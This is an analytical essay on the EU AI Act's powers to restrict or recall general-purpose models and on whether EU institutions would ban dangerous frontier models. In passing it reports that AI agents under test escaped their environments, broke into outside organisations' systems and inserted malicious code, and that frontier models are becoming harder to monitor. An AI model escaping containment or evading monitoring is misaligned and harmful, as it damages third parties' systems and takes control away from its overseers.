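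These are all "requests" under the Act, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists grounds that include breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation and not carrying out an Article 93 measure. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

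Article 101 does not add daily penalties to the maximum fine of 3% of turnover. On financial grounds alone, a company that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe might prefer to pay the fine and keep selling. The Commission could presumably make a new request and impose another fine, and few large companies would want to defy it openly. Still, the power to recall a model depends more on the provider's cooperation than the word "recall" suggests.

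### What the Commission has done with these powers

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

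During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

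By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

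Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission has publicly threatened to use its strongest powers but has used only its weakest.

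That is a fairly normal pace for a regulator, and the legal position is difficult. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The companies can rely on the exclusion for research and testing in Article 2(8) if the models were not yet on the market. The exclusion is harder to apply if a company was running a new test on a model it already sold.

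The Commission can argue that Article 55 applies even to unreleased models, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development". That word would add little if the duty covered only what happened after release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A provider could answer that the duty begins only once a model is on the market, and that the provider must then look back at how it developed the model.

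The Commission might also point out that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data outside the laboratory, which poorly describes an agent that escaped by accident. If the Commission loses this argument, its rules for models will be much weaker against dangers that arise before release, and an amendment to Article 5 that covers only release would not address those dangers.

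### One office for the model and the product

The AI Office already enforced the rules on general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made it responsible for most AI systems that providers build on their own models. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists the exceptions, which include critical infrastructure, products covered by EU safety law, and systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

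The AI Office therefore oversees the large developers' main chatbots under two sets of rules. If tests showed that one of these chatbots could persuade lonely users to hand over their savings, the Office would ask whether the chatbot, as a system, breaches point (a) of Article 5. It would also ask whether the provider of the model inside the chatbot had dealt properly with harmful manipulation, one of the Code's named risks. Article 5 would require a link to significant harm to people, and the model rules would require a large-scale risk, but much of the evidence would be the same.

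The AI Office has stronger powers over the system than over the model, though. *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows it to enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The rules on models give it no comparable power of inspection. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that disobeys its decisions about a system. For a company with an annual turnover of 20 billion euros, that is about 2.7 million euros a day, on top of any fine.

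If the legislature added a capability-linked point to Article 5, the office enforcing it against the largest developers would already know their models well. It could use what it learned from inspecting a chatbot to assess the underlying model, since the Omnibus limits the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole. This removes one practical objection to mixing the two kinds of rule.

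National authorities still supervise most products that start-ups build on another company's model. The AI Office may also have too few staff to do both jobs. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

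### Is withdrawal under Article 93 already a ban?

The Commission can use Article 93 against a model even if its provider means no harm and nobody has yet misused it. It can act on what evaluators found the model able to do, and the model can end up withdrawn from sale in all 27 member states. Unlike the current Article 5, Article 93 applies directly to models. A developer that has just received a request to withdraw its model might see little practical difference between that and a ban linked to capabilities.

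For everybody else, the differences are large.

| | Prohibition in Article 5 | Withdrawal under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Every company the ban covers, from the day it applies | The provider that receives the request |
| Usual timing | Before release | After release |
| Who decides that a danger is unacceptable | The Parliament and the Council, in the law | The Commission, for one model at a time |
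| Source of the threshold | The wording of the prohibition | Largely the provider's own tiers and criteria |
| Highest fine with a turnover of 20 billion euros | 1.4 billion euros | 600 million euros |

If two developers released equally dangerous models in the same month, both would break the law on the first day under a prohibition. Under Article 93, neither would have to withdraw its model until the Commission asked, and the Commission might investigate only the better-known company. The other could keep selling for months, though it might already be in breach of Article 55. If the Commission decided not to act against either, that decision would be very hard to challenge, because Article 93 provides only that the Commission "may" act.

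The timing is a bigger problem for models that anyone can download. A recall cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded, so a rule that applies only after release can come too late to achieve anything.

Under Article 93, if a provider offers during a structured dialogue to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that commitment binding and close the matter. Because the Commission has this option and must act proportionately, it would probably remove a model from the market only if the provider could not or would not make it safe. In practice, the power would then resemble the ban on image generators without adequate safeguards more than a release threshold.

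Defenders of the current arrangement reply that a fixed list is the wrong tool for capabilities that change every few months. The Omnibus took about eight months to become law, even though few people opposed its new prohibitions. A threshold written into Article 5 could easily be out of date before it applied, because every ordinary model had exceeded it or the test behind it had stopped measuring anything useful. The Commission can adjust the systemic-risk class by delegated act, and a company can revise its tiers as soon as it learns that a test is misleading.

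The questions about monitoring are a good example. Hardly anyone negotiating the Act in 2023 would have proposed prohibiting models that are hard to monitor. In 2026 the Commission could ask about monitoring under the existing rules. When the evidence is uncertain, it can also respond proportionately by asking for more tests or a restricted release, whereas a prohibition would require it to decide whether the model was legal.

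Flexibility can also lead to weaker limits. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company may have good reasons for such a clause, but a threshold it can change in response to competitors protects the public less than a legal one.

The case for flexibility is convincing where experts still disagree about how dangerous a capability is. It is weaker for a few capabilities that hardly anyone expects to change their mind about, such as giving serious help with starting an epidemic. Even as the tests for that capability change, people will probably still agree that nobody should sell a model that has it without reliable safeguards.

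The legislature could put that judgement in the chapter on models instead of Article 5. It could amend Article 55 so that no provider may release a model while a named risk remains unacceptable, and let the Commission set minimum tiers by delegated act, within the Treaty's limits on such acts. This would turn the Code's central commitment into law and extend it to companies that have not signed the Code.

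Such an amendment would need the same legislative procedure as a new prohibition. The lower fines would apply unless the legislature also changed Article 101, and the amendment might still not cover specialised biological models outside the systemic-risk class. The annual review would not prompt the amendment, because it does not cover Article 55.

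## Whether the EU institutions would pass such a ban

A new point in Article 5 and a tougher Article 55 would need the same political support. For the EU to ban the release of dangerous frontier models, three things would have to be true:

1. The Commission would propose the ban, or accept it if others added it to a bill.
2. The European Parliament would form a majority for it.
3. A qualified majority of member states would vote for it in the Council.

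If each of the three had an even chance and none affected the others, the ban would have a one in eight chance. But they do affect each other, and a single event could shift them all. A serious attack using a frontier model would make all three more likely, while a trade dispute with the United States over AI would probably make them less likely. Much also depends on which ban is proposed. A ban on models without adequate safeguards would require far less of everyone than a release threshold, which would keep a model off the market however careful its developer was.

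### Would the Commission propose or accept it?

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave her State of the Union address to the Parliament on 16 September 2026. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports a warning that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". Von der Leyen cited AI agents that had escaped from their environments and inserted malicious code, and called for Europe to "pace the frontier".

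That phrase comes from an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published four days earlier. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei urged rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly, let outside evaluators work in-house, and seek an exemption from American competition law so that the laboratories could coordinate. Von der Leyen offered to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help, but gave no date and named no companies.

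The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the initiatives in von der Leyen's speech, lists three on AI, none of which is a new prohibition. The Commission would convene the laboratories, keep working with like-minded countries on matters such as model evaluation and early warning, and present plans in November for AI in industries such as health and transport. In the speech, von der Leyen mentioned the AI Act as an existing law, calling it "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place".

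The reasoning in von der Leyen's speech gives little support for a ban. She relied mainly on chief executives who say it is time to slow down work on "self-recursive" models, apparently meaning models that help to improve themselves. The danger from such models arises inside laboratories, most of them outside Europe, and a ban on European sales would do little to reduce it.

The economic part of the speech fits a ban even less well. Von der Leyen argued that Europe can get the most value from frontier technology without developing it. That depends on foreign companies continuing to sell their best models in Europe, which a release threshold could prevent. The Commission is also trying to lighten regulation. Von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026) credits 12 omnibus proposals with reducing administrative burdens by around 17 billion euros a year. The Commission would therefore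 need a strong reason to propose banning products that many businesses use.

Since the speech, the Commission has focused much of its effort on international agreement. In October, Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, pointed the Parliament to existing forums such as the G7, the G20 and the United Nations AI summits. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, named the same three forums in November and warned that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to recur. The EU had failed to win over President Trump, but hoped for more progress after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress, though this would take time.

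This preference for a global pact is reasonable because the EU cannot regulate training in California. But the preference does not rule out a European ban in the meantime, and the EU adopted the AI Act without waiting for a treaty. If the Commission made a global pact a condition for acting within the EU, a ban could be many years away.

The Commission is much more likely to accept a ban than to propose one. It accepted the 2026 prohibitions even though others had added them to a bill meant to simplify the rules. In that case, however, it had already acknowledged a gap in Article 5. It has stressed that it can already restrict or recall frontier models, so it would probably argue at first that a ban was unnecessary. That argument would be hard to sustain if the Parliament and most governments disagreed. Because the Commission has warned about these models so openly, it would struggle to oppose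 a modest ban on releasing them without safeguards, though it could more easily oppose a release threshold.

### Would the Parliament form a majority?

The Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes broad support for international cooperation, including with China, and disagreement about the EU's own rules. Several members compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons.

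Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for "a strategic AI restraint treaty", like past arms control treaties. It would build on the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed on voluntary principles for developers of advanced AI, but its rules would be binding and would cover the United States and China. Lagodinsky also cited escaped agents and AI systems' growing skill at hacking as reasons for stronger safeguards. A ban in Article 5 would address the same worry but, unlike a treaty, could not reach development in other countries.

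Alexandra Geese, another German Green, objected to leaving the rules to the companies and told the chamber, referring to Amodei's essay, that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba also rejected self-regulation and wanted the EU to convene a global forum. Members who oppose self-regulation would presumably view a ban favourably, though some may be content with strict enforcement of the EU's existing rules on AI models.

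The most promising position for supporters of a frontier ban came from the centre-right. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He also proposed incident reports, liability rules and mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market. Mandatory testing is close to a release threshold, because a test that no model can fail has little point. Voss's proposal is for an international regime, but a member who accepts such tests has more or less accepted that some systems should not go on sale.

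Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of Voss's political group, took almost the opposite view. Kokalari, who had been one of the two rapporteurs on the Digital Omnibus on AI, complained that the Greens and Socialists wanted more rules while European companies were losing ground to American and Chinese rivals, and said they were on a "different planet". Kokalari argued that Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules.

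The objection that a ban on frontier models would hurt European competitiveness is stronger for customers than for developers. The ban would apply first to the most capable models, which European companies do not make, and it might help a European developer whose models were below the threshold. But a German engineering firm that had to use a weaker coding model than its American competitor would be at a disadvantage immediately.

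The disagreement between Voss and Kokalari matters because their group, the European People's Party (EPP), could decide the vote in Parliament. When the current Parliament first met in July 2024, the EPP had 188 of the 720 seats, while the Socialists, the liberal Renew group, the Greens and the Left had 312 between them. If everybody voted, those four groups would need 49 more votes for a majority, and the EPP is the obvious source. The outcome could therefore depend on whether about a quarter of the EPP shared Voss's instincts rather than Kokalari's. This assumes that the other four groups would be united, which is optimistic because some liberals are likely to share Kokalari's worries about competitiveness.

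### What the November resolution asked for

Three weeks after the debate, on 12 November, the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The Parliament needs 361 votes to formally request a legislative proposal, so it might appear to have the majority that a ban would require.

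The content does not support that reading. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) describes a text mainly about how AI affects elections, public debate and the work of the EU institutions. One passage calls for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications. It also calls for safeguards that do not needlessly hamper innovation or competitiveness. The requests that EUbusiness lists include new Charter rights to protect a person's identity and likeness, reform of European electoral law, and a small unit inside the Parliament to monitor AI, but not an addition to Article 5.

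The demand in that account closest to a prohibition is that AI must never replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. Like the original eight prohibitions, this concerns a use of AI, and it would apply regardless of how capable the model is.

The Parliament also used a weak procedure for the November resolution, an ordinary own-initiative report (2025/2118(INI)). When it formally requests a law under Article 225 TFEU, the file has the code INL, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. The resolution still matters in the annual review, where the Commission has to take the Parliament's positions into account. The 405 votes are good evidence of concern about AI, but poor evidence of how the Parliament would vote on a ban, because a member could vote for a nuclear-style treaty at no cost to any company and still vote against a ban that would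 remove a popular product next year.

### Would enough governments agree?

Governments of some of the largest member states have resisted strict rules for models before. In November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiation on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. They preferred codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to protect, Mistral AI and the start-up Aleph Alpha respectively. With the support of any fourth country, the three could have blocked the Act. They eventually accepted a compromise, and the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text in February 2024.

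In 2025, political pressure was for lighter rules. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called in June for a pause in applying the Act, and in November France and Germany asked for a year's delay to the high-risk rules. In the first annual review, most of the governments present saw no need to change the Article 5 list. These positions predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems, so they are weak evidence of what the same governments think now.

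More recently, in the October debate, Commissioner Síkela defended the withdrawal of the AI liability directive by blaming "a big reluctance by the Council" and the lack of any prospect of agreement. The Commission has an interest in blaming others for a decision that many members of the Parliament disliked. Still, the directive would only have helped victims to claim compensation. If governments could not agree on that, they would probably struggle to agree to ban some of the most useful software on the market.

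The best evidence that the EU institutions would pass such a ban comes from early 2026, when Spain and France pushed in the Council for a ban on nudification apps and Germany supported it. Less than three years earlier, France and Germany had both opposed binding rules for AI models. Evidently they will support a prohibition if the harm is plain and their own industries lose little.

Governments also have a direct interest in AI that can hack, because they are responsible for hospitals, tax offices and power grids. But they would not necessarily favour a ban, since a model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network can help the hospital fix them, and attackers might get a similar model elsewhere. A release threshold would deny the hospital the model too. Governments would find a ban on inadequate safeguards much easier to support, because it could let the developer offer the model to customers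 whose identity and purpose it had checked.

An early sign of a change in position might come from the AI Board, which can recommend revising Article 5 on its own initiative. At its meeting on 18 November, according to Uuk, the Board heard a review of recent technological developments, and member states shared their experience with the rules on prohibited practices. It expects to meet again in early March 2027.

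### What campaign groups ask for

Three organisations that work on AI risk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Two members of the Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The letter, which Uuk summarises, describes 2026 as a turning point because the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and AI systems had attacked European IT systems. It makes three main requests:

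- The Commission should fully enforce the model rules and the Code of Practice, if necessary by removing models from the market.
- The EU should build the capacity to check what developers report about themselves, such as how much computing power they use and how their models score in evaluations.
- The EU should back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

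That list does not include a new prohibition, although these groups are among the most likely to want one. Two of them, CeSIA and The Future Society, helped to organise the 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree internationally by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. They may think that using existing powers is faster. A new amendment is also tactically risky, because once the Commission proposes to reopen the Act, opponents can use the same bill to weaken the rules on models. Campaigners have just seen the Omnibus delay the high-risk rules.

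Risto Uuk has come closer to asking for a ban. Uuk leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, and told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacks "clear red lines". It also lacks an answer for a system that nobody can show to be under meaningful human control. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. Red lines could be added to Article 5 as new points, but a ban on development would run into the Treaty limits. Neither the quotation nor the statement specifies a European law.

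Other critics of the industry distrust this approach. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Commission President von der Leyen repeat Amodei's language "almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening digital rules alongside the industry. Both might support a strict law, but they would probably not campaign for one based on the developers' own account of the danger. A frontier ban would then lack some of the allies that a ban on nudification apps could count on.

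### The industry's case against a ban

The companies disagree. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down on the day it appeared. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued a few days later that competition already gives laboratories an incentive to build safely.

Zuckerberg's argument works for harms that customers notice. A company will leave a supplier whose coding agent deletes its files. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack somebody else, because the damage falls on people other than the buyer and seller. Competition can also reduce safety, and the EU has warned that it is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing.

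Amodei, Altman and Musk may not support a ban. In his essay, Amodei asked for coordination among laboratories, with outside evaluators. A developer can want that and still oppose a European law that bars its products from sale, particularly if the law applies to the leading company sooner than to its rivals.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were hurting their ability to compete. They would have a more concrete objection to a ban on frontier models, since many of their companies would lose a tool they use. They could also say, with some justification, that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably enough to tell them in advance which models would be banned.

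According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics of von der Leyen's plan noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe. This is a strong objection to the idea that the EU can set the pace of research, but a weaker one to a ban on release, because a foreign developer would still have to comply if it wanted European customers.

### Why the 2026 prohibitions were easier

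| | 2026 prohibitions | Ban on dangerous frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Women and children, in images that spread publicly | Some hacked organisations; for weapons, mostly people at future risk |
| Defenders of the product | Very few | Developers, business customers and politicians worried about competitiveness |
| Suitable bill | The Digital Omnibus, with a firm deadline | No equally good fit |
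| Cost of complying | Filters and other safeguards | Similar for a safeguards ban; loss of the model under a release threshold |
| Existing powers | The Commission had found a gap | The Commission can already seek a model's withdrawal |

The lack of a suitable bill may be the easiest of these obstacles to overlook. Several digital proposals are in progress, but a ban on frontier models would not fit well in any of them. One omnibus concerns data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents. The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple computing capacity in the EU, so the Commission could argue that banning the most capable models would defeat the Act's purpose.

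The EU Kids Act, which von der Leyen announced in the same speech, comes somewhat closer. It would restrict children's access to social media and is expected to cover AI chatbots. Von der Leyen promised that platforms would have to prove they are safe. A rule against chatbots that harm children might fit in the bill, but a rule about biological weapons would be hard to connect with its subject.

A safeguards ban would remove some of the other differences. Developers that already filter requests about weapons would lose little, and few people would want to defend a company that doesn't filter them. The 2026 prohibitions passed partly because they let general image generators stay on sale, and a majority for a safeguards ban would probably require the same concession.

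### What could change the balance

A serious attack in Europe using a publicly available model would do the most to help a ban pass. It would cause visible harm to victims and give the Commission the evidence of harm it demands. If the model had no real safeguards, the case for banning models that lack them would be very strong. If the attacker had got past good safeguards, more people would ask for a release threshold. If the attacker had downloaded the model, the case for restricting open-weight release would be stronger.

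Even then, the EU might not act as quickly as it did in 2026. The Council adopted its position on the nudification ban about ten weeks after the Grok scandal began, because the Omnibus was already under negotiation. If no suitable bill were under negotiation, supporters would have to wait for the Commission to draft one.

The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could move opinion on a ban either way. If the Commission got the companies to improve security or withdraw a dangerous model, governments would have less reason to add a prohibition. If a company refused to comply, or a court held that the model rules do not cover systems under test, the argument that existing powers are enough would be much weaker. Such a ruling would be a more direct argument for changing the model rules than for banning release, but the Commission would then have to propose a bill amending the Act,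 and others could try to add a ban to it.

An international agreement would also make a ban more likely to pass. If the United States and China accepted the same limits on releasing dangerous models, Kokalari's objection about competitiveness would lose most of its strength, and the EU would have an agreed text to put into law. American legislation with a similar threshold would help too, though less. If the United States threatened tariffs in response to a European ban, governments would be less likely to support it, especially those whose economies depend on exports.
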